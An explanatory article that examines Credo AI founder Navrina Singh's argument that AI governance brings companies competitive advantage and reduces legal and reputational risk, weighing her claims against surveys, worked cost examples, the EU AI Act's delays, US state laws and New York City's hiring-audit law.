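# Navrina Singh on responsible AI as a competitive advantage and business imperative

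## Who Navrina Singh is and what she means by AI governance

Navrina Singh is an engineer and entrepreneur who founded Credo AI in 2020 and is its chief executive. Credo AI sells software for AI governance, meaning the policies, roles, tests and records by which an organisation oversees the AI it builds, buys or uses. In interviews and talks since at least 2023, Singh has argued that companies that govern their AI well win customers, avoid costly failures and adopt AI faster. She presents governance as both a competitive advantage, which lets a firm do better than rivals that lack it, and a business imperative, which every firm needs to stay in the market.

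Singh's company sells the kind of AI governance she recommends. It describes its business as a governance platform with advisory services (Credo AI, 2025), so any company she persuades is a possible customer. Her commercial interest is a good reason to want independent evidence, though it doesn't make her argument wrong.

Singh came to AI governance from product work. She grew up in India, moved to the United States at 19 and started out as a hardware engineer, then spent almost twenty years building mobile, cloud and AI products at companies including Qualcomm and Microsoft. *Credo AI Founder Navrina Singh on Responsible AI*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Madrona on 30 March 2023, traces the idea for her company, Credo AI, to a robotics team she once ran. Watching robots work beside people in a factory made her ask how anyone would control them if they went unchecked.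 Later, while running a conversational AI team at Microsoft, she concluded that software acting on people's behalf raised the same question. Engineers knew how the systems worked, but the policy and risk staff who had to answer for them mostly did not. She calls this gap an "oversight deficit". By July 2025, investors had put about $43 million into Credo AI, she told the podcast of Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange.

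In April 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce appointed Singh as one of the first 27 members of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. It is unclear whether she is still a member. Members serve three-year terms, so her first ended in 2025, and the commerce secretary may grant a second. HumanX's *Navrina Singh*, a speaker biography for an April 2026 conference, describes her membership in the present tense, while Stackforce's *Navrina Singh* uses the past tense. NIST's official page, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, does not include a list of members, because the agency provides that list only on request. As of July 2026 the committee had no meetings scheduled.

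### What the software does

Suppose a large employer in New York buys a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. The employer did not build the tool and can't easily inspect how it works. Singh used hiring tools as an example in *How to make AI more responsible*, a Pioneers of AI episode released on 27 November 2024. She worried that such a tool might leave out a demographic group because its makers had not trained it on people from that group.

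Singh told Madrona that the platform begins with what she calls context, meaning the laws, standards and internal rules that apply to a given use of AI. For the hiring tool, these would include New York City's law requiring a fairness audit, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the employer's own hiring policy. Credo AI turns them into a "policy pack" with two kinds of requirements. Some are measures that an engineer can compute, such as the share of applicants from each group whom the tool recommends. Others are checks on process, such as whether a named manager reviewed the tool before the company bought it.

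The next step is assurance, meaning evidence from testing or audit that a system meets stated requirements. The platform tests data sets, models, inputs and outputs against the policy pack, and also checks the company's processes. Testing whether the hiring tool treats groups alike requires records showing each applicant's group and how well they actually fit the job. Singh said that Credo AI gets such data in two ways. It has built reference data with outside vendors for uses in high demand. When a customer mainly wants standardisation or regulatory compliance, it tests on the customer's own data, because those customers are "not looking for that independent check". This limits what a clean report can prove, because an employer that tests the tool on its own past applicants learns nothing about the kinds of people who never applied.

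The last stage, which Singh calls translation, turns the evidence into documents for different readers. Executives get a dashboard of risks, auditors get a disclosure report, and a regulator may get an impact assessment. The company can also publish a statement telling consumers, who in this example are the job applicants, what precautions it took.

Credo AI's software sits between the systems engineers use to develop and monitor models and the systems lawyers and risk officers use to track a company's obligations. Credo AI does not build or run the hiring tool itself. Singh told Madrona that most of the rules pending in 2023 would require an audit at least once a year, which she thought was too slow for systems that change from week to week. She thinks checks should begin before the employer starts using the tool and continue for as long as it runs.

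The product has grown since then. In 2023 Credo AI was adding tests for toxic language and policy packs on copyright for generative AI, including one for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. In 2025 it connected its platform to Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI applications, so that developers meet the requirements at the design stage. Credo AI now also sells a registry of AI systems and a way to detect "shadow AI", the AI tools that employees use without their employer's knowledge, and it has added a standard for AI agents. All of these follow the same sequence of requirement, test and report. These descriptions come from Credo AI, and they don't show how accurately a policy pack reflects a law or how often the tests catch a faulty tool.

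### What she means by responsible AI

In a 2023 interview with Madrona, Singh complained that companies face a "soup" of terms, and her own usage has changed. In that interview she described AI governance as a framework of regulation, company policy and good practice in a sector, which together guide how an organisation develops, buys and uses AI. She called responsible AI "literally the accountability aspect", meaning putting the framework into effect so that the organisation could prove its systems to be safe, sound and effective, and likely to cause very little harm. (She said "very little" because she regards no harm at all as an aspiration for now.) By these definitions, the city's law and the employer's hiring policy are part of governance. Responsible AI is the work of deciding who answers for the hiring tool, testing it and showing the results.

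In *Keeping artificial intelligence real*, a podcast episode that the consulting firm McKinsey released on 11 October 2024, Singh used the terms differently than before. She called responsible AI "an outcome that really needs to be defined by the organization" and governance the practice that leads to it. Governance now includes the testing and record-keeping, and responsible AI is the result they are supposed to produce, such as a hiring tool that treats applicants the way the employer has decided it should.

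The 2023 definition set some standard of its own, since a tool that harmed many applicants would fail it whatever the employer's policy said. The 2024 definition lets the employer set the standard, which is what critics of company-led governance object to. Singh does not leave the employer entirely free, however. On *Pioneers of AI* a month later, she listed outside standards that a company can adopt alongside its own rules, including the NIST framework, the EU AI Act and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. She also said that researchers have about 21 definitions of fairness, so somebody has to choose. She is right, because an employer could ask that the hiring tool recommend equal shares of each group or that it judge each group with equal accuracy, and a tool can pass one of these tests while failing the other.

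The later usage is clearer because it separates the work from its result, but Singh doesn't always keep to it. When the host of *Pioneers of AI* asked how she thinks about governance, she called it "really the competitive advantage that companies need". This makes more sense as a claim about what governance achieves, which needs evidence, than as a definition, which would exclude any programme that brought no advantage. By July 2025 she was telling Intercontinental Exchange that she hoped to "eradicate the word responsible", because she thinks accountability should be an ordinary part of building AI.

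Under either definition, governance differs from compliance, which means meeting the requirements of a law or standard. An employer that only commissions the fairness audit for its hiring tool and files the result has complied. Singh calls this the "checkbox" approach and told McKinsey that firms which stop there will not be the winners. Governance in her sense would also cover questions the audit leaves out, such as whether the vendor keeps the data it receives for 60 days when the employer's policy doesn't allow it to keep any.

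The distinction is less clear in her business than in her talks. She told Madrona that customers buy the platform partly to comply with existing or upcoming rules. Her strongest markets in 2023 were financial services, insurance and human resources, which she described as regulated sectors. She also reported growing interest from technology companies and others that face fewer rules.

### Her steps for a company

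Singh says most business leaders do not know where their organisation uses AI, so the first job is to draw up a registry of every AI system. The New York employer might find that two divisions had bought different screening tools and that recruiters in a third were pasting applications into a chatbot. She insists that the organisation's leaders then agree on what "good" means for each use. They also have to choose tests that measure it.

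After that the company decides who is accountable. The people she wants involved include data and AI chiefs, risk officers, those in charge of privacy and, "most importantly, impacted users", who for a hiring tool are the applicants. The company can then standardise, applying the same tests and keeping the same records for every hiring tool in every division. It keeps measuring, and may revise its registry, its tests or its idea of "good" based on the results.

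A small firm could do most of this with a spreadsheet and some meetings. Software becomes hard to avoid at the standardising step, where Singh argues for tooling, especially for the large companies that make up most of her customers. The steps she described to McKinsey and *Pioneers of AI* leave the hardest decisions to the company, including what the pass mark for the hiring tool should be and who should withdraw it if it fails.

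### Whether Credo AI coined the term

The term "AI governance" is older than Credo AI, though Singh told *Pioneers of AI* that the company "created and coined" it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* through Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in 2018, two years before Credo AI was founded. Dafoe's subject was also much broader than Singh's. He asked how humanity could manage the arrival of advanced AI, including the politics between states, whereas Singh is mostly concerned with how a company monitors systems like the hiring tool.

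She has a better claim to having helped create the market for AI governance early on. In the same answer, she said that no such market existed in 2020 and that her company worked hard to persuade industry analysts to recognize one. Analysts now do. The research firms Forrester and Gartner both published reports on AI governance software in 2025, and Credo AI advertises its place in them. It is hard to tell how much of this was her doing, because new laws and the spread of generative AI also pushed companies toward AI governance. Credo AI calls itself "category-defining" in its press releases, which is boastful but more defensible.

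### Where she makes her case

Most of Singh's audiences are people who buy, fund or manage AI. Besides the Madrona, McKinsey and *Pioneers of AI* podcasts, she appeared on the New York Stock Exchange's programme in July 2025 (NYSE, *July 2025 Rewind*, 2025) and in The Neuron's *AI Governance Unpacked* (2025) on 19 August. She spoke at conferences of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, every year from 2023 to 2025 (IAPP, *Navrina Singh*). She also described her company's work to a US Senate forum on AI on 29 November 2023 (Singh, *Written Statement of Navrina Singh*, 2023).

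At Cisco's AI summit in Palo Alto in January 2025, Singh predicted that governance would become a "strategic advantage" within three years (Cisco, 2025). This was more cautious than her statements the previous autumn, when she described the advantage as already existing. SiliconANGLE's *Unpacking Cisco AI Defense* (2025) put the audience at about 150 people, including executives from about 40 of the Fortune 100 companies. Her company, Credo AI, also invited senior AI and governance leaders to its own event in New York on 22 October 2026, with Microsoft as its partner (*The AI Trust Summit 2026*).

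Some of Singh's hosts are also Credo AI customers. In October 2025 Credo AI (2025) named Mastercard, Cisco and McKinsey as users of its platform, and all three had speakers at its summit that year. Cisco and McKinsey may have become customers only after hosting her, but neither was likely to ask her hostile questions. McKinsey's Lareina Yee did usefully ask how governance had given companies an advantage over the past year. Singh replied that the better organisations were changing their mindset and realigning around their values, but she named no company and gave no figures.

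## Customer trust and faster adoption as a source of advantage

Singh told McKinsey that companies should treat governance as a way to build trust, "so they can land customers faster and retain them longer". She expanded on this in *GRC in Generative AI with Navrina Singh*, a 2024 webinar run by Fiddler AI, which sells AI monitoring tools. She said there that governance also shortens procurement and lets a firm adopt new AI tools sooner.

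Singh's argument starts with the buyer, who usually can't see how an AI product works and so hesitates to buy it. Governance gives the buyer something to judge, such as test results and a record of who approved the system. A seller with this evidence ready can answer the buyer's questions at once and close the sale earlier. Singh says less about why customers would then stay, but presumably the seller has fresh evidence to show at each renewal. Similarly, staff who know which uses of AI their employer allows don't have to wait for lawyers to consider each one from scratch, so they can adopt more systems.

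On Pioneers of AI, Singh compared AI to a Ferrari or a Bugatti, and governance to its brakes and pit crew. A driver who trusts the brakes can drive at full speed on the straight because she knows she can slow down for the corner. The pit crew keeps the car fit to race, much as monitoring keeps an AI system within its limits after launch. The comparison explains well why a control might make someone faster. But a driver learns at the first corner whether the brakes work, while a company can use a biased hiring tool for years without noticing, so governance may make the company confident without protecting it.

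Singh also sorts companies by how they respond to generative AI. In 2023 she told Madrona that the "extremely cautious" companies ban it, the careless ones wait for an accident before they act, and the clever ones adopt it with governance alongside. She expected the first two groups to lose. But her clever customers were also fairly cautious. Those in regulated sectors kept language models out of high-impact decisions and used them for things like marketing and customer support. She also advised companies to try new tools in a small test bed before opening them to everyone. The three labels fit particular uses of AI better than whole companies, since a bank could sensibly ban a chatbot from credit decisions and use it in marketing.

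The latest form of the claim concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Publicity for Credo AI's October 2026 summit included the line "Governance isn't the tax on agentic AI" and the claim that governance is the only way to trust agents. Governance does resemble a tax in that a firm pays before it sees any return, so Singh needs to show that it earns back more than it costs. Companies spent 7% of their AI budgets on AI ethics in 2024, on staff, training, tools, consultants and research, according to *The AI ethics trust engine*, an October 2025 report by the IBM Institute for Business Value on a survey of 915 executives.

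### Whether buyers can tell governance from paperwork

Singh told Fiddler AI that a company buying a finished AI product may not be able to see its data or how the vendor built it. Credo AI's platform therefore lets the buyer send the vendor a questionnaire about data sources, tests and results. This saves time, but the vendor answering the questions also wants to make the sale. Vendors have little reason to pay for tests if a well-written document earns them just as much trust.

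Many buyers check less than that. AuditBoard, which sells audit software, surveyed more than 400 audit and risk professionals, according to FF News. Some 92% were confident they could see where their suppliers used AI, but only two-thirds of organisations formally assessed the AI they bought.

Senior managers might not recognise good evidence if they had it. The accounting and consulting firm EY asked 975 executives at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion to pick the right controls for five AI risks (*Companies advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes*, 2025). On average, only 12% answered correctly. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. A large bank would leave this work to specialists, who may do better, but the people who sign the contract would struggle to check their advice.

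Sellers often have AI governance policies but can't prove they follow them. In a survey covered by Claims Journal (2026), 61% of insurance executives said their boards had set AI governance policies, but many insurers lacked the means to test those policies or prove that staff followed them. Wilson (2026) reported on a separate survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, in which 78% of senior leaders were not fully confident of passing an AI governance audit.

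In *10/10 Vision*, Singh (2024) declared that the era of "governance theater", responsible AI that is "more performance than practice", was over. The 2026 surveys suggest that it was not. She told Fiddler AI that her company was working on a common standard of evidence, similar to SOC 2, the audit report that software firms use to show customers how they protect data. Such a standard could help a great deal, because evidence separates good vendors from bad ones only when the bad ones find it hard to produce. A vendor with a faulty hiring tool could easily fill in a questionnaire, but would find it much harder to pass an outside auditor's test on applicants whom the vendor did not choose.

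### Whether evidence of care raises trust

Even genuine evidence may not raise trust overall, because people may also learn from it that AI is involved. A job applicant who learns that an auditor tested the ranking software may not have known that software ranked her, and the employer could lose more trust by revealing this than it gains from the audit. A bank shopping for hiring software already knows that it is buying AI, so the audit can change only its trust in that product. Singh's claim is therefore more plausible for sales between companies than for the general public, although she wants firms to publish such evidence for consumers too.

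The survey evidence is mostly sellers' opinions of how their customers feel. In the IBM Institute for Business Value survey, 61% of executives named increased trust as a benefit of spending on AI ethics. They also credited that spending with a 22% improvement in customer satisfaction, retention and recommendation scores over 12 months. Customers were not asked why their scores had changed. By contrast, in Deloitte's *Banking on trust*, a 2026 report on AI governance at banks, 84% of consumers said they would switch provider if their financial institution mishandled their data. They may not actually switch. Even if they would leave over carelessness, a bank can't infer that they would reward it for an audit.

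Researchers could measure the effect directly by offering procurement staff the same product, attaching an audit report for a random half of them, and recording who bought it and how long they took. An experiment with the public would also need a group who weren't told that the product used AI, to separate the effect of the audit from the effect of disclosing the AI. Without such results, the size of the trust effect is a guess, and it is unclear whether the effect on adoption among consumers is positive or negative.

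### Whether governance speeds up adoption

Singh told Fiddler AI that most of her customers put generative AI systems into use in weeks, when it might otherwise have taken years. She attributed this to Credo AI's software, which sorts each proposed use by risk. Marketing images for internal use are approved automatically, while a chatbot that answers employees' questions about their benefits needs tests and a person's approval because it handles sensitive records. A company without such a system might send both to the same committee and delay the marketing images unnecessarily.

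This saves time only for a company that would otherwise review everything. A careless company that reviews nothing moves faster still, at least at first, and such companies seem to be common. In EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), 85% of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting, and 52% of department-level AI projects had no formal approval or oversight. Singh doesn't recommend exhaustive vetting either, so the 85% are not all rejecting her advice. The 52% figure is stronger evidence of carelessness. Governance would slow those projects down at first, so the case for it rests on the failures, fines and scandals it might prevent.

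The most striking figures in favour of speed come from IBM (2026), which surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April with the research firm Oxford Economics. Organisations that built control into their AI systems ran 16 times as many agents as those with manual governance, and had 25% fewer incidents and 18% higher operating margins. Both groups had some governance, so the comparison doesn't show what a firm with none would gain by introducing it. The result favours automated controls over manual ones, which helps companies that sell automation, as IBM and Credo AI both do. IBM also grouped the organisations partly by how prepared and efficient they were, so some difference in performance was to be expected.

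PwC, another accounting and consulting firm, makes a claim close to Singh's. In *The AI trust dividend* (2026), Bates and Henderson wrote that organisations with high trust get AI approved, adopted by staff and accepted by customers in weeks, while others take months or never manage it. They gave no data for these timescales, but they described a British bank that wanted an AI assistant for its staff and worked with PwC to test more than 1,400 of its answers. Some risks exceeded what the bank would tolerate, so the team added controls. Accuracy on complex tasks rose from 40% to 85% after the testing and some reworking of the prompts, so the bank had fixed much of the problem before staff came to rely on the assistant. This example supports governance better than most of the surveys do, but it shows that testing improved the product and has little to do with customers' trust.

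### What the surveys of financial returns measure

Several surveys link governance to profit or growth, but some measure only what respondents believe. In *Perceptions of Agentic AI in Organizations*, Ackerman (2025) found that 57% of respondents (25 of 44) saw a strong connection between responsible AI practices and financial performance. Ackerman, writing for a master's programme, recruited them through LinkedIn and professional networks, and about 60% worked in technology. Ackerman acknowledges that the study is qualitative and that its results don't generalise.

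PwC described the results of its larger survey in two ways. PwC (2025) reported that nearly 60% of executives say responsible AI "boosts ROI and efficiency". *Driving value through Responsible AI*, a PwC interview about the same survey, reports that 58% say it "can enhance" returns. Executives could agree with the second wording without having seen any returns.

Other surveys compare companies with more governance to those with less. The Global Institute of Credit Professionals, a professional body owned by Fitch Learning, counted the governance practices at credit organisations. Among those with eight or nine practices, 67% reported high impact from AI, against 23% of those with one or none, according to TechInformed's *Credit firms with more AI governance report higher impact*. The Datatech Times' *GICP study links AI governance to credit sector outcomes* (4 September 2026) gave the difference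 as "nearly three times". Respondents rated the impact themselves, and it need not have been financial. Organisations reporting high impact had also made an average of about 2.6 changes to jobs, hiring and workflows, compared with just over one at those reporting low impact. These changes might explain the results as well as governance does.

EY found that companies with real-time monitoring of AI were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report improved cost savings. The same executives reported both the monitoring and the results, and all of them had some responsibility for AI at their company. Those who had paid for monitoring may have been inclined to think it worked. EY also had an interest in a favorable result, because it sells advice on AI governance.

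A more careful survey, by the IBM Institute for Business Value, measured spending. It found that the quarter of organisations devoting the largest share of their AI budgets to ethics credited AI with 30% more operating profit than the lowest quarter did. That figure is relative, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. If AI had raised operating profit by 6% at the low spenders, it would have raised it by 7.8% at the high spenders. IBM's AI Ethics Board sponsored the work, and a laboratory that IBM runs with the University of Notre Dame paid for part of it. The researchers wrote that ethics spending explains only a modest part of AI's benefit and that the link most likely reflects how mature an organisation's use of AI is.

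Reverse causation is a serious problem for all these comparisons. A bank whose revenue is growing can afford more risk staff, better training and monitoring software, so a survey would find governance and growth together even if governance had caused none of the growth. Good management could also produce both. Either explanation would fit Deloitte's report that a 10-point rise in a bank's score on Deloitte's governance index went with an average 10% uplift in revenue growth.

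Some surveys also start with companies that already succeed with AI. Bates and Henderson reported that "AI leaders", the 20% of companies that capture most of the value from AI, are 1.7 times as likely as others to have a responsible AI framework. The sample in PwC's *AI Performance survey April 2026* (2026) was 1,217 senior executives, mostly at large listed companies. A manager deciding whether to adopt a framework needs the reverse figure, the chance that a company with one becomes a leader. If 40% of other companies had a framework, 68% of leaders would. Out of 1,000 companies, 136 leaders and 320 others would then have one. Only about 30% of the companies with a framework would be leaders, compared with 12% of those without one, and that gap would not show whether the framework or the success came first.

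A stronger study would follow the same companies before and after they adopted governance, and compare them with similar companies that adopted it later. Credo AI's customers could supply some of the data. Singh told Fiddler AI that Mastercard, Northrop Grumman and Booz Allen had found that governance brings trust and resilience to their brands. She told the technology company NTT that firms which put governance first "don't slow down innovation; they accelerate it". She did not say in either interview how long any customer's sales or launches took before and after it adopted governance. Publishing those figures for even one customer would support her case more than another survey of executives.

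### Two vendors and a bank

An invented example shows what a company would gain if Singh is right about both trust and speed. Two vendors, Alder and Birch, offer a bank similar hiring software for $600,000 a year. The bank spends three months on demonstrations and price, and then its risk team asks how each tool treats applicants from different groups. Alder has already paid $40,000 for an independent audit, so the risk team can review it and approve the purchase within a month. Birch must first commission tests, which take two months, and the risk team then needs a month to review them and approve the purchase. Alder can therefore close the deal in four months and Birch in six.

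Earning revenue two months earlier is worth $100,000 to Alder, or $60,000 after the cost of the audit. Alder gains far more if the bank is in a hurry and Birch loses the contract. This is a competitive advantage because Alder has something that Birch lacks.

Birch notices and buys the same audit, as does every other vendor, and now they can all close a sale in four months. The bank gets tested software two months sooner, but Alder is no longer ahead of anyone. Alder also can't drop the audit to save the $40,000. The audit has become a business imperative because the bank now expects one and won't consider a vendor without it.

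Singh often describes responsible AI as both a competitive advantage and a business imperative, but the two claims need different evidence. If governance is an advantage, firms that have it should outperform firms that don't, and the gap should shrink as rivals catch up. If it is an imperative, firms without it should lose contracts or go out of business, which could happen even if the remaining firms earned nothing extra. A survey that finds higher profits among well-governed companies is evidence for the first claim but doesn't test the second. Singh sometimes describes governance in terms that fit the imperative better. She told Fiddler AI that it is "the hygiene factor" that makes AI work, and in management jargon a hygiene factor is something that hurts a business when missing but doesn't set it apart when present.

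Her racing car analogy contains both ideas. No team wins by having brakes, because every car has them, but a fast pit crew can win a race. Similarly, an advantage from governance could last if it came from something rivals can't simply buy, such as years of test results or staff who know which failures to look for. Credo AI's platform alone can't provide that advantage, because a customer's competitors can buy it too. The more widely the company sells its software, or gets buyers to accept a common standard of evidence, the sooner its customers lose any head start.

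Among large companies, much of the head start from adopting responsible AI early may already be gone. Organisations in EY's 2025 survey had adopted an average of seven out of ten responsible AI measures, and for each measure, fewer than 2% of respondents had no plans to adopt it. A governance programme no longer distinguishes a large firm from its rivals, but the ability to pass an audit still might, because few of the leaders in Grant Thornton's survey were sure they could pass one.

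## Lower legal and reputational risk as a reason to invest

Singh also argues that governance spares a company losses. She told Madrona that it is "that insurance policy you wish you had when you are in that accident", and that paying for it after the accident is too late. The accident might be a lawsuit over a hiring tool, a fine or a scandal. Because she expects more regulation, she wants companies to start before it arrives. These savings don't depend on customers noticing what the company has done, unlike the gains from trust and speed.

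### Where the insurance comparison fails

AI governance aims to prevent losses rather than compensate for them as insurance does. An employer that tests its hiring tool may find that it rejects too many women and withdraw it before anyone sues. If someone sues anyway, the governance programme won't cover the damages, so it is sensible to have insurance as well.

A company can reasonably pay more for insurance than it expects to claim, because the policy covers a loss that might otherwise ruin it. Governance only makes a loss less likely and doesn't limit its size. To decide how much to spend on governance, the company therefore needs to know how much it reduces that likelihood, and Singh gave Madrona no figure.

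Her comparison works best for governance records, which can help a company after something has gone wrong. Connecticut's SB5, a law that takes effect in October 2027, lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing when judging a discrimination claim. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, note that the law doesn't explicitly require bias audits. An employer there might test its tools mainly to have evidence if it is sued.

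### When prevention pays for itself

Suppose a firm uses AI in 40 ways, from screening applicants to answering customers' questions. Each use has a 2% chance per year of causing an incident, and an average incident costs the firm $3 million in fines, legal fees, repairs and lost business. The firm can expect 0.8 incidents a year (40 × 0.02), at a cost of $2.4 million. If governance halves the chance of an incident, the expected loss falls to $1.2 million. A governance programme that costs $1 million a year would then leave the firm $200,000 a year better off on average.

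If weaker enforcement cut the average cost of an incident to $2 million, the expected loss without governance would be $1.6 million, and halving it would save $800,000. The same programme would then lose the firm $200,000 a year, although the AI would be just as likely to harm someone as before. The programme breaks even when an average incident costs $2.5 million. These sums count only what the firm pays, not what a rejected applicant loses.

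The firm would also find it hard to tell whether its programme worked. If incidents happen independently of one another, the chance of a year without any is about 45% with no governance and 67% with it. After such a year, a manager who spent nothing may conclude that governance is a waste of money, while one who spent $1 million may give the programme too much credit.

The firm can govern its riskier uses more closely than the rest. If five of the 40, such as hiring and lending, account for most of the expected loss, it could test those thoroughly and only register the others. That would cost less than treating all 40 alike and might pay off even if enforcement is weak. Credo AI's software already sorts uses by risk, which makes this saving possible.

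### The EU AI Act's delays

In March 2023 Singh told Madrona that the EU AI Act would take effect that year and that enforcement would follow within two years. She expected it to be ten times as groundbreaking as GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The EU did not publish the final Act until July 2024. Its first bans took effect in February 2025, and most of its other rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act*, dated 21 October 2026.

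The rules that matter most to an employer or a bank don't apply yet. The European Commission's *AI Act* explains that the Act treats CV-sorting software and credit scoring as high-risk. The requirements for these uses were due to take effect in August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. The requirements for high-risk AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

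The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. The EU presumes that a company which follows such a standard complies with the matching part of the Act. A company that took Singh's advice in 2023 had to build its programme without knowing what would earn that presumption. It may have to redo some of the work, while a company that waited can now start from the published standard.

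The delay makes an early start less valuable, but it isn't a good reason to wait until late 2027, because finding every AI system in a large company and testing the risky ones takes time. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. If so, companies will still have to do most of the work.

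Singh also told McKinsey that she expected a "Brussels effect", with other countries adopting frameworks like the AI Act as they had after GDPR. South Korea passed a law in December 2024 that sets duties for "high-impact" AI, but Canada's AI bill, one of several foreign efforts that Singh told Madrona she was involved with, lapsed in January 2025. GDPR took years to influence other countries' laws, so it is too early to call her forecast wrong, but the EU's postponement gives other governments a reason to wait.

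### State laws in the United States

In 2024, Colorado passed an AI Act similar to the European approach, aimed at high-risk decisions such as hiring and lending, but it never took effect. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the replacement as narrower. From 1 January 2027, a company that uses automated tools in these decisions must tell people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it and say how to ask for a human review.

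Individuals can't sue under the new law, according to a Chinese-language news report, 葉's *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (2026). The attorney general enforces it, and until 2030 a company gets 60 days to fix a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated. The attorney general has also promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise doesn't bind future enforcement and gives businesses nothing concrete to plan around. Even so, a company that breaks the law by mistake will probably pay little at first, which weakens the case for spending $1 million on prevention. Companies can still be sued for discrimination under other state law, where they share liability with their software suppliers according to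 fault.

Illinois is stricter. Cunningham and Witt explain that since January 2026, employers there commit a civil rights violation if their use of AI in employment decisions has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. The state has postponed its detailed rules on how employers must notify workers. California's regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law.

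Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. But six months later, states were regulating more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase these laws and has contested every federal attempt to override them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

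Singh told Madrona in 2023 to expect many state and local rules, and she was right. A national employer now has several sets of rules to follow, which favours one standard programme over a separate response to each law. But companies can still pay little for breaking these laws, as employers in New York City have found.

### How employers responded to Local Law 144

Singh has used New York City's Local Law 144 as an example in several interviews. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's selection rate is 0.8 of the men's. A US rule of thumb treats any ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the law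 sets no minimum.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours for *Auditing the Audits* (2025) and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could buy the same software and only one of them would need an audit.

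The city did little to find out who should have complied. The New York State Comptroller examined its enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so employers that have ignored the law may not continue to avoid enforcement.

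For some employers, complying may have been riskier than keeping quiet. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A published audit with a low ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. This complicates Singh's insurance argument, because a company that tests its tools may produce evidence against itself. Acting on bad results would reduce that risk, and laws like Connecticut's let an employer cite its testing in its defence.

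A good result may also prove little. Gerchick and colleagues found that the audits often lacked demographic data, and that many tools could fall below 0.8 once people with missing data were counted. If 20 more women had applied in the example above without stating their sex, and the tool had rejected them all, the true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120 and the true ratio 0.67, but the audit's ratio would still be 0.8.

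Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers responded to the law by giving up AI hiring tools altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing it. This avoided the legal risk, but Singh considers such a response too cautious. To her credit, she told Madrona before the law took effect that the question was how the city would enforce it.

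### How long the damage to a reputation lasts

Researchers can measure how much a scandal costs shareholders with an event study, which compares a company's share price after the news with the price expected if it had followed the market as usual. The method works best over a few days, because over several months other news also moves the price. Researchers also have to look at what happened later to learn whether the damage lasted.

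Facebook is a well-known case, though its scandal concerned data more than AI. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of users without their consent. Facebook's shares fell roughly 18% within two weeks, from about $185 to about $152. By 10 May they were back above $185, and Facebook's monthly users increased in every quarter of that year. In July the shares fell 19% in one day after the company forecast slower growth and higher costs. The scandal may have contributed to that fall, because the company was spending more on security and privacy. The $5 billion penalty that the US Federal Trade Commission imposed in 2019 was a clearer lasting cost.

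In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard made a factual error in an advertisement. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell about 8% in a day but were above their earlier price by that summer. Investors were probably less worried about Bard's accuracy than about Google losing ground to Microsoft, which had announced its own AI search engine the day before.

Both companies dominate their markets, so their users had few alternatives. But a hiring-software vendor with five large customers could lose all of them after one scandal and never recover. Two recoveries don't show what a typical company would lose, but they suggest that a sharp fall in the share price doesn't reliably predict lasting harm. In Facebook's case, the legal cost is easier to establish than the reputational damage.

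### Why Credo AI's customers buy

Singh told Madrona that companies buy her software to standardise governance across scattered AI projects, to see the risks of all their systems together, and to comply with current or coming rules. Her strongest markets were regulated sectors, and she said that human resources had joined them largely because of new regulation. Later in the interview, however, she said that managing compliance and brand risk "comes little bit secondary" to competing in AI.

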